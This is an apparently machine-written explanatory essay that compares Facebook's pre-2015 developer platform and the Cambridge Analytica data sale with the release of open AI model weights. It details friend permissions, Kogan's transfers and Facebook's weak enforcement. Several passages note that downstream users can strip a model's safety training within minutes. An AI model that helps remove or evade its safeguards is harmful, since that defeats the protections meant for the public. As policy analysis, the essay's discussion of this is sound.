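# Facebook's open developer platform before Cambridge Analytica as an analogy for releasing AI model weights

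## The comparison between Facebook's platform and open-weight AI

Facebook Platform is the set of tools and rules through which outside developers build apps on Facebook's data. An app requests that data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or services from another. Until 2015, users who installed an app could also let it collect data about friends who had not installed it. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz app that did this. He sold data on about 30 million US users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. (*It is Free and Always Will Be* (2018) repeats an early press figure of over 50 million profiles.) Facebook's rules for developers banned such sales. When the company learned of the sale in December 2015, it told the recipients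 to delete the data, but it could not get the data back. The sale became a public scandal in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to testify about it before Congress.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Together with the code to run them, the weights are the working model. Most people use AI through hosted access: the model stays on its owner's servers, and they type into a chatbot or connect their own software through an API. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how it behaves. Using a modified model can take little effort. David Evan Harris, who teaches at Berkeley, writes in *How to Regulate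 Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (2023) that one of his students took 15 minutes to install "Llama 2 Uncensored" on a laptop. Someone had made this version of a Meta model by removing its safety features. The student and Cambridge Analytica were both downstream users, meaning people or organizations that use data or a model after it has left its first owner.

Releasing only a model's weights is less open than full open source. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer releases nothing else, and most people in the debate use the word the same way.

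One reason for the comparison is that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later published the weights of its Llama models. The word "API" can mislead here, because an AI company's API returns answers while the model stays on the company's servers, whereas Facebook's API gave developers the data itself, which they could then keep. The counterpart of Facebook's old API is therefore the download page for a set of weights. An equivalent of an AI company's API would have let Kogan query Facebook's data without taking a copy of any of it.

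### The argument in five steps

No single author seems to have set the whole argument out. Its parts are in print, though, and in order they run as follows:

1. A company gives outsiders a copy of something valuable.
2. It controls what they do with the copy only by written rules.
3. It cannot see what they do.
4. It cannot take the copy back.
5. When somebody misuses the copy, other people bear the harm.

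For Facebook, these claims are all about the past, and the record supports them at least in outline. Most of the people whose data Kogan sold had never used his app, though how much harm they suffered is disputed.

Apart from the harm, the comparison is about how releasing weights works, whichever developer does it. One of its claims is that misuse is restrained "only by written rules". After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models, a Meta policy director replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* pointed out that Meta had no way to stop it. Its reporter asked Meta how it enforced the policy, got no answer, and could find no public case of enforcement. The word "only" is still a little too strong, because developers also train their models to refuse dangerous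 requests. That protection is weak, since a downstream user can remove it (in minutes, according to Transformer), but Facebook's data had nothing like it.

The evidence is firmer that a developer can neither monitor nor recall released weights. A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses each of these powers over any downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise finds no way to roll back all existing copies of a published model. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that governments could still reach the platforms that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them,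 contrary to the usual conclusion that nothing can be done. He argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where few ordinary users would follow it. The fourth step still holds, because the developer cannot recall the weights, but his argument suggests that governments could limit the model's use.

Some of the harm from releasing model weights has been documented, and some is only predicted. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agree on measuring marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Someone who wants to cause harm but cannot get one model may be able to use another just as good. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about practical biology relevant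 to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which reports the result, adds that open models already available from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. This can be seen as reassuring about the release of gpt-oss-120b, but also as alarming about the combined effect of open releases.

A causal claim joins the two halves of the argument: Facebook's loss of control over copies of user data produced the Cambridge Analytica affair, so the same loss of control over model weights will produce comparable harm. None of the five steps contains this claim, and someone could accept all five and still reject it.

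The steps also leave out what the recipients gain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* borrows a list of five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Two are the familiar losses, since the developer can no longer monitor use or rescind access. The other three are benefits, because more people can use the model, they can adapt it, and they can run it on their own machines. All five follow from the user having a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which opposes open release of the most capable systems, still credits open weights with private use, independent audits, reproducible research and better service for neglected languages. An argument that leaves out these benefits can't show that a release is a mistake, even if it shows that the release is risky.

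### Who has argued something like it

Jonathan Taplin, a writer and director emeritus of the Annenberg Innovation Lab at the University of Southern California, has come close to making this comparison. His 2024 opinion piece in The Hill, *Move fast and break things?*, takes its title from Zuckerberg's old motto for Facebook. Taplin argues that the company profited from moving fast and left everyone else to deal with the damage, and that it is now doing the same with AI. Once weights are public, he writes, nobody can rescind them or control what a criminal or a hostile state does with them, and Meta can't even see how they are used. He argues that publishing the weights lets Meta walk away from the consequences, and he thinks readers should recognise "a familiar pattern for this company".

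Taplin's piece mentions neither Cambridge Analytica nor the developer platform. He is concerned with wider damage to privacy, mental health, civil discourse and culture. Much of his case also rests on the character of one company, Meta. If Meta's habits are the problem, the history of Facebook is a reason to distrust Llama, but it gives little guidance about weights published by Moonshot or a university.

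Harris bases his argument on the properties of the weights themselves. He told a Senate hearing that he worked at Facebook and then Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams responsible for election integrity and responsible AI (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). He prefers the word "unsecured" to "open-source", partly because a licence will not deter a user who is already breaking the law. His article gives nine reasons why unsecured models are the better choice for people with bad intentions. Developers cannot monitor misuse of these models, limit how much anyone generates, or recall a version that turns out to be dangerous, so he calls a release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". He would pause new releases until developers meet a set of safety requirements, and hold developers liable for misuse that they could reasonably have foreseen. But he accepts that some unsecured models pose no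 threat, and he would let developers release any model if they can show that nobody can use it for harm.

This argument applies to every publisher of weights and does not depend on Facebook's history. When Harris drew on that history before the senators, one of his examples concerned competition, not copies. In 2018 Facebook chose to show fewer viral videos, and TikTok took the audience. Harris concluded that voluntary restraint loses to a less scrupulous competitor.

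Few people mention Cambridge Analytica when they argue about releasing model weights. Digital Citizens Alliance's *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People* cites the scandal as a warning for AI, but its point is that lawmakers should have questioned Zuckerberg sooner, since Facebook already had 2.2 billion users when they did. Senator Richard Blumenthal expressed the same fear of doing "too little too late" again at the 2024 hearing. In June 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the spread of Meta's first LLaMA model. Their letter cites the company's consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission but doesn't mention the scandal.

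The closest thing to a theory behind the comparison comes from research on privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the "copy problem". Anyone who shares information gives the recipient control over its use. No technical limit then prevents misuse, though the law or public disapproval may punish it afterwards. The paper was concerned with sensitive data, such as hospital records and electricity meter readings. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI models. It attributes the main worries about releasing a model partly to the copy problem, and argues that access through an API solves the problem because the owner can enforce rules and withdraw the model if it proves harmful. Kogan's sale of Facebook data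 fits the definition of the copy problem, but neither paper builds its case on Facebook, so this is a small inference from the definition.

### What makes an analogy a good guide

An argument by analogy infers a further similarity from accepted ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the conclusion of most such arguments does not follow with certainty. The support can be strong or weak, and counting similarities is a poor way to judge its strength. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test, which *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* takes as its starting point. The shared features must be causally related to the outcome in the known case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same relation holds in the new case. For example, if faulty wiring burns down a house, a neighbour has reason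 to worry about having the same wiring, but not about having the same paint.

Another analogy for open weights has already been tested in a similar way. Zuckerberg defends Llama by comparing it to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept part of the likeness: with Llama as with Linux, many outsiders can look for flaws. But Linux improved because those outsiders could also read the source code, rewrite it and send their changes back. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it, so much of what made Linux succeed is missing. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also blame the software analogy for policymakers' habit of treating a model as simply open or closed, which makes an outright ban look like the natural alternative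 to publication.

Under Hesse's test, the strength of the Facebook comparison depends on what caused the harm there. If the cause was that copies of the data had left the company's control, released weights share it completely. If the cause was that the data described identifiable people who had not consented, weights mostly do not share it, because they are not records about individuals, though a model can memorise fragments of its training data. If the cause was how Facebook weighed growth against other people's privacy, the lesson applies to Meta's models and perhaps no others. More than one of these causes may have contributed.

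In another respect, however, a publisher of weights has fewer choices than Facebook had. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that the owner of factual information can share some facts and keep others back. Facebook could stop giving apps data about a user's friends and still give them the user's own data. A model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and Shevlane sees no middle point at which users know enough to do only good with it. Microsoft researchers tried to find one when they worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might write offensive things. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could do everything with it.

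Which cause was responsible at Facebook is partly a matter of record. The answer depends on what data the company's API shared and with whom, what Facebook knew in 2015 and whether acting sooner would have helped, and whether recovery failed because of too little effort or because nobody can recall a copy. For weights, the questions are whether a publisher is in a worse position than Facebook was, how much harm has followed from releases so far, how much of it would have happened anyway, and who is legally responsible for what a downstream user does. Another question is what everyone else would lose if companies stopped publishing weights, which Facebook's own retreat from openness in 2015 may help to answer.

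## How the Graph API gave apps the data of users' friends

Facebook introduced the Graph API in April 2010 to give apps one standard way to read its data. Facebook's *Graph API*, the developer documentation from December 2012, describes the site as a network of "objects", such as people, photos, events and pages, linked by "connections", such as friendships and likes. Each object had an ID. A developer read an object by sending Facebook's servers a web address containing its ID, and followed a connection by adding the connection's name to the address. Anybody could read public information this way. An app needed a user's permission to read more, and that permission could also cover her friends' data.

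### One request, step by step

Suppose Anna wants to take a personality quiz, and Ben is one of her Facebook friends. When she opens the quiz, the app sends her to a Facebook page and attaches a list of the permissions it wants, known as the scope. O'Reilly's *Implementation Example*, from a programming manual, prints a request of this kind whose scope includes a friend permission, `friends_about_me`. A quiz that wanted friends' birthdays, locations and page likes could have sent:

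```
client_id=APP_ID&redirect_uri=APP_PAGE
&scope=friends_birthday,friends_location,friends_likes
```

The permission names are real. *Collateral damage of Facebook third-party applications* (Symeonidis, Biczók and colleagues, 2018) gives the first two as examples, and *getLikes* (Barbera), the manual page for a tool that downloaded friends' likes, gives the third.

Facebook then shows Anna a permission screen listing the categories of data the app wants. The first is "access my basic information". *Third-Party Apps on Facebook* (Wang, Xu and Grossklags, 2011) explains that this includes her list of friends as well as her name, picture and gender. She cannot approve some items and refuse others during installation. Ben sees no permission screen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook did not require developers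 to ask people like Ben, and sent their data with only the app user's permission. The complaint is one side's case, but much of it rests on Facebook's internal documents.

If Anna approves, the app receives a code. Sample code that Facebook published in about April 2011 shows what comes next: the app sends the code back with a secret of its own, and gets an access token in return. The token is a string of characters that the app attaches to later requests to show that Anna has authorised them. The app can now ask for her friend list, and then for facts about the people on it:

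```
/me/friends?access_token=TOKEN
/me/friends?fields=name,birthday,location&access_token=TOKEN
/BEN_ID/likes?access_token=TOKEN
```

Here "me" stands for Anna. The first line follows Facebook's documentation exactly. The other two are illustrations built from documented parts. The second adds the `fields` parameter, which lets a developer choose the items to return, and the third replaces "me" with Ben's ID.

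The Graph API's replies went to the developer's server, where they could be stored. Facebook expected developers to store them, and it documented "real-time updates" for keeping the stored copies correct as people changed their profiles.

Kogan's quiz collected much the same items as this example. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2019) lists name, birthdate, gender, location and page likes, both for the people who took the quiz and for their friends. He could have asked for more, since the U.S. Department of Justice lists 30 kinds of data that apps could collect about friends, including photos, check-ins, work history and relationship details.

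The interface's one firm limit was that an app could not go on from Anna's friends to their friends. Bernie Hogan, who had written a program that mapped people's Facebook networks, approved of this limit in *What you can and can't get from Facebook* (2010). He thought the API "very liberal", and perhaps too liberal in some cases, but he saw access to a friend's own network as surveillance. Facebook's product manager Simon Cross pointed to the same limit in a 2013 training video, when he told developers that the data they could get about friends was "very limited" (quoted in Digiday's *'The data hasn't gone away'*). Even with this limit, an app with a few hundred thousand users could reach tens of millions of their friends.

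### What friends could do about it

Ben may well have thought he had already protected his data, because Facebook let him restrict his posts and profile details to "Friends". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his friends' apps could still get this information, though nothing on the main privacy page indicated that. To keep his data from those apps, he had to find the separate page for apps and scroll to a setting at the bottom called "Apps others use". There, Facebook explained that people who could see his information "can bring it with them when they use apps" and listed the categories he could switch off. By default, Facebook shared every category except religious and political views and "interested in" (the gender a person wants to date).

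A user could also switch off Facebook Platform altogether, but then could not use any apps. The warning beside that switch described what friends could no longer share with the user, but omitted what Facebook was sharing about the user.

People who used no apps had little reason to open the apps page. In 2012 Facebook put a reminder at the top of the main privacy page that the people you share with can pass your information on, "including apps". It removed the reminder about four months after a Federal Trade Commission order on its privacy practices took effect.

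It is unclear how many people knew about the setting. The Department of Justice says only that a "very low percentage" of users changed it, and some of the others may have known about it and not cared. Hogan's post is weak evidence that some did not know. He built Facebook apps, yet when he published a picture of his own settings, he wrote that he believed they were the default, so he was not quite sure himself.

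Sandy Parakilas managed data protection for Facebook's apps in 2011 and 2012. He told the UK Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that nobody reads the terms in which Facebook described the sharing, and that few if any of the people whose data reached Kogan would have known about it (*Oral evidence*, 2018).

Indifference is probably not the main explanation. When Symeonidis and colleagues asked 114 people about the practice, most were concerned and wanted to be told when a friend's app could collect their data. The researchers had recruited them from their own circles, so the result is weak evidence about Facebook users in general. The Department of Justice cites a 2013 survey by Facebook itself that also found users worried about sharing data with apps.

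An app could also expose information that the person who installed it had set to private. Wang and colleagues describe a user who had set her birthday to "Only me" and then approved an app called Happy Calendar 2011. The app made a picture calendar of her friends' birthdays, added her own, and posted it where her friends could see it.

### How many apps asked for friends' data

In December 2010 Wang and colleagues recorded what information was requested by the 200 most popular apps in each of nine categories, 1,800 in all. They could use only the 1,305 apps that displayed a permission screen. All of these asked for basic information, which gave them the user's friend list, but only 148 (11.3%) asked for further information about those friends. Weighted by monthly users, the share was 8%, or about 68 million of the 858 million user-and-app pairs.

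The share seems to have held steady. Symeonidis and colleagues found that more than 10% of the apps in a public dataset from 2012 to 2014 requested friend permissions.

Even one app in ten could expose many people, because such an app could collect a person's data if any of their friends used it. If a fraction *p* of all users have installed an app, and people install it independently of each other, a person with *f* friends has at least one friend using it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*. With 200 friends, that probability reaches 80% when only 0.8% of users have the app. Friends tend to install the same apps, which lowers the probability somewhat. Still, in simulations on networks of a million users, Symeonidis and colleagues also put it above 80% for an average user and a popular app such as TripAdvisor.

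The U.S. Department of Justice cites reports, discussed by Facebook's senior managers, that more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day by 2014. These reports are the best evidence that Kogan's quiz was doing something ordinary when it collected friends' data, although Kogan broke the rules by selling it.

### From 270,000 installs to 87 million people

Kogan's company hired a survey firm, which paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install the app and take the quiz. Facebook later estimated that the affair had affected up to 87 million people. That is up to about 322 people per install.

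Facebook's estimate of up to 87 million people implies that the roughly 270,000 quiz-takers had an average of about 320 friends each, which is high. Parakilas's evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee used an average of 200, which gives 54 million people, close to the 50 million then reported in the press. Even 54 million assumes that no two quiz-takers had a friend in common, and many must have. Either the quiz-takers had far more friends than average, or 87 million is well above the true number. Facebook was estimating a maximum, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

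The SEC gives a much lower figure, about 30 million, or about 111 per install, because it counts only US users whose data Kogan actually passed to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook's estimate covers everyone, in any country, whose data the app might have received, so it measures how far the friend permissions reached. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed.

The figures also help separate two of the possible causes of the scandal, Facebook's loss of control over copied data and the friend permissions. Without the friend permissions, Kogan would still have sold his copy, and Facebook would still have been unable to get it back. But the copy would have covered only the 270,000 people who approved the app, and it is hard to imagine the same scandal. This suggests that the loss of control made the sale possible, and that the friend permissions greatly increased the number of people it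 affected. Released weights clearly share only the first cause, though misused weights might reach large numbers of people in some other way.

### Why Facebook shared so much, and on what terms

Facebook wanted to grow. Parakilas told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that developers would build, for free, features that Facebook lacked, and that those features would bring more people to the site more often. In exchange, Facebook offered developers an enormous audience and "a ton of data". Some apps had a good use for data about users' friends. A game like FarmVille needed a player's list of friends, and the music service Pandora could recommend songs based on what a listener's friends liked.

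To register an app, a developer had to agree to the Platform Policy. According to the SEC, since at least 2012 the policy had banned developers from selling user data or transferring it to anyone who intended to profit from it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an app could also request only the data it needed to run or to improve the user's experience. Its developer could not pass any data, including "aggregate, anonymous, or derivative data", to an advertising network or data broker, directly or indirectly. Derivative data means scores, predictions or models computed from the original data, so the ban covered conclusions about people as well as their profiles.

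This was strict on paper, but Facebook checked very little before it gave apps the data. An automated tool confirmed that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not review the policy itself. It also routinely granted broad permissions without asking whether the app needed them. Enforcement therefore depended on catching developers after they already had the data.

That was Parakilas's job for 16 months. He told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that when Facebook heard of a violation, it could call the developer and demand an explanation, demand an audit of the developer's storage, ban the app or its maker, or sue. He could not remember one physical audit in his time there, and lawsuits and bans were rare. Mostly he phoned developers and threatened them with the other options. Facebook also learned of few violations, and most reports came from journalists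 or a developer's competitors.

Parakilas left before Kogan created his app in November 2013, so his evidence describes the system Kogan entered, not how Facebook handled Kogan's case. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a similar account of the years that followed and alleges that the penalty for breaking the rules, and how quickly it came, depended partly on how much the developer was worth to Facebook. In 2013, for instance, the company considered cutting off data to apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising and asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data.

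Facebook could still count the apps' requests, because every request went through its own servers. When it audited a set of apps in September 2013, it found that they had made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 for each of its monthly users. An employee wrote that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason."

Facebook could see what data outside developers took, but not what they did with it. A sudden increase in the data an app requested was at least a warning sign. A publisher of model weights gets less information, because a person needs to download a model only once, and the download looks the same whether the purpose is medical research or fraud.

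### What Facebook expected to go wrong

Some of Facebook's thinking at the time is public because of a lawsuit. Six4Three, a small software company, had obtained internal documents while suing Facebook, and the UK committee ordered Six4Three to hand them over. The committee published a selection on 5 December 2018, according to the publications list in the UK Parliament's *Disinformation and 'fake news'*.

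In a 2012 email quoted by Gizmodo, Zuckerberg tells Sam Lessin, a Facebook executive, that he doubts leaks are as big a strategic risk as Lessin thinks. He accepts that there is a clear risk "on the advertiser side". He also writes "I think we leak info to developers", but he can't think of a case in which data went from one developer to another and "caused a real issue for us", and he asks Lessin for examples.

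A single email is weak evidence of what a company believed. Research Live's *Parliament releases Facebook documents* reports Facebook's objection that the published documents were selective and lacked context. Zuckerberg was also asking a question, and may have been open to a good answer. But his test was whether a leak had caused trouble for Facebook, and someone could sell the data of millions of people without causing any as long as nobody found out.

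His lack of examples was also weak evidence that leaks were rare. If Parakilas is right, Facebook audited almost nobody and relied on rivals and reporters to tell it about violations, so it would have known of few leaks even if there were many. Similarly, the strength of the argument that releasing weights must be safe because no disaster has followed so far depends on how likely we would be to notice one.

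Other people at Facebook had thought about worse cases. Parakilas says he mapped the platform's weak points, listed possible bad actors, including data brokers and foreign states, and showed the document to senior executives responsible for the platform and for privacy. He does not know whether Zuckerberg heard of it. He no longer has the document, so this account rests on his word. There were also public warnings, and Wang and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that had found numerous apps passing identifiable user information to advertising companies. This may be the kind of risk Zuckerberg had in mind when he mentioned advertisers.

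### The restriction of 2014 and the year of grace

Facebook had changed its mind about friend permissions by August 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice quotes an internal document from that time in which the company wrote that users should not be able to "act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. Two months later, senior managers observed that developers were widely misusing the permissions.

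Facebook announced the change publicly on 30 April 2014, at its F8 conference for developers. It promised that from then on "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves". A new version of the Graph API put this into effect. According to manchunlam's *Graph API Version Upgrade*, a programmer's notes on the change, the new version removed every friend permission. A request for Anna's friend list now returned only those friends who had authorised the same app. The quiz could get Ben's likes only with Ben's own permission. Facebook also began to review any app that requested more than a user's public profile, email address and friend list.

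The new rules applied immediately to new apps, but developers whose apps were already on the platform could keep collecting friends' data for another year, until 30 April 2015. The Department of Justice alleges that Facebook did not tell users this. Facebook also privately let more than two dozen companies keep the old access after that date, some for years. Symeonidis and colleagues found that early releases of the new version still gave out up to fourteen profile details about a user's friends. They reported this to Facebook and had received no reply by April 2018.

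Kogan's app dated from November 2013, so it qualified for the one-year grace period. At first he used it only for his own research. According to the SEC, he signed his agreement with Cambridge Analytica in June 2014, and the survey firm recruited the 270,000 quiz-takers that summer and early autumn. By then Facebook had already announced that it was ending access to friends' data. If it had ended that access for every app on the day of the announcement, Kogan would have received the data of only the about 270,000 people who installed his app.

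## The transfer to Cambridge Analytica and what Facebook knew in 2015

Kogan built his app in November 2013 for his laboratory at Cambridge University, not for Cambridge Analytica. The laboratory was then writing research papers with Facebook staff. Kogan (2018) writes in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* that Facebook had given him country-level totals of friendships and emoticon use, and that he wanted data about individuals to go with them. He estimates that 5,000 to 15,000 people logged in through this first version, and says that none of their data went to Cambridge Analytica.

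The most detailed account of what happened next is the complaint that the SEC, the US securities regulator, filed against Facebook in July 2019. Facebook settled, so the SEC never had to prove its allegations at trial. But Kogan's account of who received what agrees with the SEC's on most points.

### The agreement of June 2014

Cambridge Analytica approached Kogan in early 2014. It wanted to target election advertising by voters' personalities, and it knew of a study that linked personality to Facebook likes. It first tried to buy an existing dataset, a large collection of Facebook personality data called myPersonality, which was owned by David Stillwell, another Cambridge psychologist. By Kogan's account, Stillwell spent a few months considering a sale and then refused, because he had told his users that the data was for academic work.

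Stillwell, his colleague Michal Kosinski and Kogan then proposed to collect new data and run it through a model that Stillwell and Kosinski had already built. Stillwell and Kosinski asked for $500,000. Cambridge Analytica thought this unreasonable and left the data collection and modelling to Kogan. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he learned the necessary machine learning in a week, and that data is "far more valuable than models". The reverse is closer to the truth for today's large AI models, because someone who downloads the weights gets the result of a training run that few people could repeat.

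On 29 May 2014, Kogan and Joseph Chancellor, a researcher in his laboratory, set up a company called Global Science Research (GSR). Six days later, GSR signed an agreement with SCL Elections, a British affiliate acting for Cambridge Analytica. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the terms in *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*, its 2019 complaint against Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive. GSR would collect Facebook data on the app's users and their friends, score their personalities, and match the scores to voter records in 11 states. According to the FTC, Kogan's existing app made him an appealing partner because a new app could not have used friend permissions.

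Cambridge Analytica paid to recruit the users. GSR earned nothing from this first agreement, but it kept the data. "I was rewarded with data," Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee.

Kogan also renamed the app and replaced its terms. He said that Christopher Wylie, who then worked for SCL, supplied the new ones. The new terms no longer mentioned academic use and allowed GSR to sell the data. They also stated that GSR might collect the name and likes "of your profile and of your network".

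Survey participants read this promise: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The FTC alleges that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added it after half of the participants had refused to give the app access. The app still took each participant's Facebook ID, which leads straight to a profile, and the names of their friends. The FTC later ruled on part of this, finding in a December 2019 opinion that Cambridge Analytica had used deceptive practices to harvest the data, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica* (2019).

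Qualtrics, a survey company, recruited participants in four waves over the summer of 2014. Each participant cost three or four dollars, and Kogan puts the total at about $800,000. The FTC estimates that the app reached 50 to 65 million of the participants' friends, well below Facebook's maximum estimate. Facebook has always called the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Kogan says that was the name of a later version that only a few hundred people used.

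### How a friend who never took the survey got a score

Suppose again that Anna took the survey and her friend Ben did not. Anna's answers gave Kogan her scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Her Facebook account gave him her page likes. With both kinds of data for about 270,000 people, he could work out which likes tended to go with which scores. He had only Ben's likes, but he could use these patterns to guess Ben's scores.

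Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that building such a model takes only "a few well-understood statistical techniques". The simplest would be linear regression, which would predict Ben's extraversion as

*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* stands for one Facebook page, and equals 1 if Ben likes that page and 0 if he doesn't. A computer chooses the *b*s that make the formula's results match the survey scores of people like Anna as closely as possible. The *b*s are learned numbers, like an AI model's weights, but there are far fewer of them. Kogan may have used a more elaborate method, but the principle is the same.

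In an example the FTC gives from the earlier Cambridge research that inspired Kogan, liking the pages of George W. Bush, the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* and hip-hop could point to a conservative and conventional personality. One like reveals little, so he gave each score a confidence level and generally wanted at least 10 likes before he trusted it.

A small trial showed that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica could match Facebook users to voter records. Without this matching, the scores would have had little value to a political consultancy. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he thought the first delivery covered two or three million people in the 11 states. He has since called the scores "highly inaccurate". But even a wrong score could end up beside Ben's name in a voter database, and Ben had no way of knowing.

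### The second delivery and the second recipient

In January 2015 Cambridge Analytica agreed to pay GSR for more data. According to the SEC, it paid £200,000 (Kogan says £230,000) for data on about 30 million people in all 50 states. This time the files included profile details and some page likes as well as personality scores. Kogan says Cambridge Analytica picked about 500 pages, including those of politicians and celebrities. By his account, these made up about 4% of each friend's likes.

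Under an April 2015 addendum, Cambridge Analytica received the data that Kogan had used to train his model, according to the FTC. He made the last transfer in May. Facebook had already ended friend permissions for existing apps on 30 April, so they could no longer collect data about users' friends.

Kogan also gave data to another business, which may have received more than Cambridge Analytica did. In the autumn of 2014 he gave a business that the SEC calls "Company A" demographic data and all the page likes of about 30 million US users. The SEC's description fits Eunoia Technologies, which Wylie founded after leaving SCL. Kogan says that Eunoia received every like, along with data on who was friends with whom, and promised other commercial datasets in return. Eunoia never sent them, and in early 2015 GSR cancelled the agreement and told Eunoia to destroy its copy of the data.

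Kogan also gave an anonymised copy to his own laboratory and some predicted traits to colleagues at the University of Toronto, bringing the number of recipients to four.

### What Facebook knew, and when

It is still disputed whether Facebook knew of the misuse in September 2015 or only in December. Grewal (2019), Facebook's deputy general counsel, gives the company's side in a post, *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion*, where he says that the September rumour had nothing to do with Kogan. The table combines his account of that rumour with the SEC's chronology.

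| Date | What Facebook heard | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Cambridge Analytica might be scraping public profiles | A competitor of Cambridge Analytica |
| December 2015 | Kogan had given Cambridge Analytica personality scores made from Facebook data | The Guardian, then Kogan and Cambridge Analytica |
| June 2016 | He had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and some likes | Kogan |
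| April 2017 | Cambridge Analytica had received this underlying data | Cambridge Analytica |
| March 2018 | Cambridge Analytica might not have deleted it | Reporters at the New York Times |

In every row the information came from outside the company.

In September 2015, employees in Facebook's political advertising group asked for an investigation into whether Cambridge Analytica was scraping, or automatically collecting data from web pages. One of them called the firm a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company". According to Grewal, an engineer looked into the rumour and found no evidence of scraping. Even a thorough search might have missed Kogan, because his app had used the Graph API with Facebook's permission, and Cambridge Analytica had received its data from him.

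Karl Racine, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, was suing Facebook and had fought to publish the emails. His spokesperson said they showed employees "raising alarms about political partners" as early as September, according to CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election*. This is compatible with Grewal's account, because Facebook could distrust Cambridge Analytica, which was also one of its advertising clients, without knowing about Kogan. But the emails suggest Facebook was in no hurry. After the Guardian's report, an employee asked a colleague to "expedite the review" because the firm was "now a PR issue", so the review was apparently still unfinished after nearly three months.

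Somebody at Facebook may have known about Kogan earlier. Kogan told a US Senate hearing in 2018 that he and Chancellor had separately discussed their activities with Facebook, and that the company gave "no indication that anything was worrisome", but his remark leaves open whether either of them mentioned selling data. Facebook also hired Chancellor in November 2015, a month before the Guardian's report.

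The other hint of earlier knowledge comes from the UK committee's final report of February 2019. According to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), the committee found that three senior managers had heard of the breach before the Guardian reported it and had not told Zuckerberg. The Guardian sent Facebook its allegations before publishing them, so the managers may have heard only a few days before the report. The evidence that Facebook knew in December is much stronger than the evidence that it knew earlier.

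On 11 December 2015 the Guardian reported that Kogan had obtained data on tens of millions of users and built personality profiles for Cambridge Analytica. Other outlets repeated the story, including Fortune, where Leswing (2015) wrote the same day in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* that the data was helping Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook told the Guardian that it was "carefully investigating" and would require any company that had misused data to destroy it.

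The SEC says that a Facebook employee who administered the Platform Policy contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day. Within days both confirmed that Kogan had transferred personality scores. The employee concluded that this broke the policy and told them to delete the data. Facebook could act this quickly because Kogan was a registered developer and the Guardian had named his customer. Someone who publishes model weights for anonymous download might not know whom to contact after a similar story.

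Even so, in December 2015 Kogan and Cambridge Analytica admitted to the scores but not to the underlying data. It took Facebook six months to get a fuller account from Kogan, in a certification attached to a settlement, and sixteen months to get one from Cambridge Analytica. Both also certified that they had deleted the data, but Cambridge Analytica's claim later proved doubtful.

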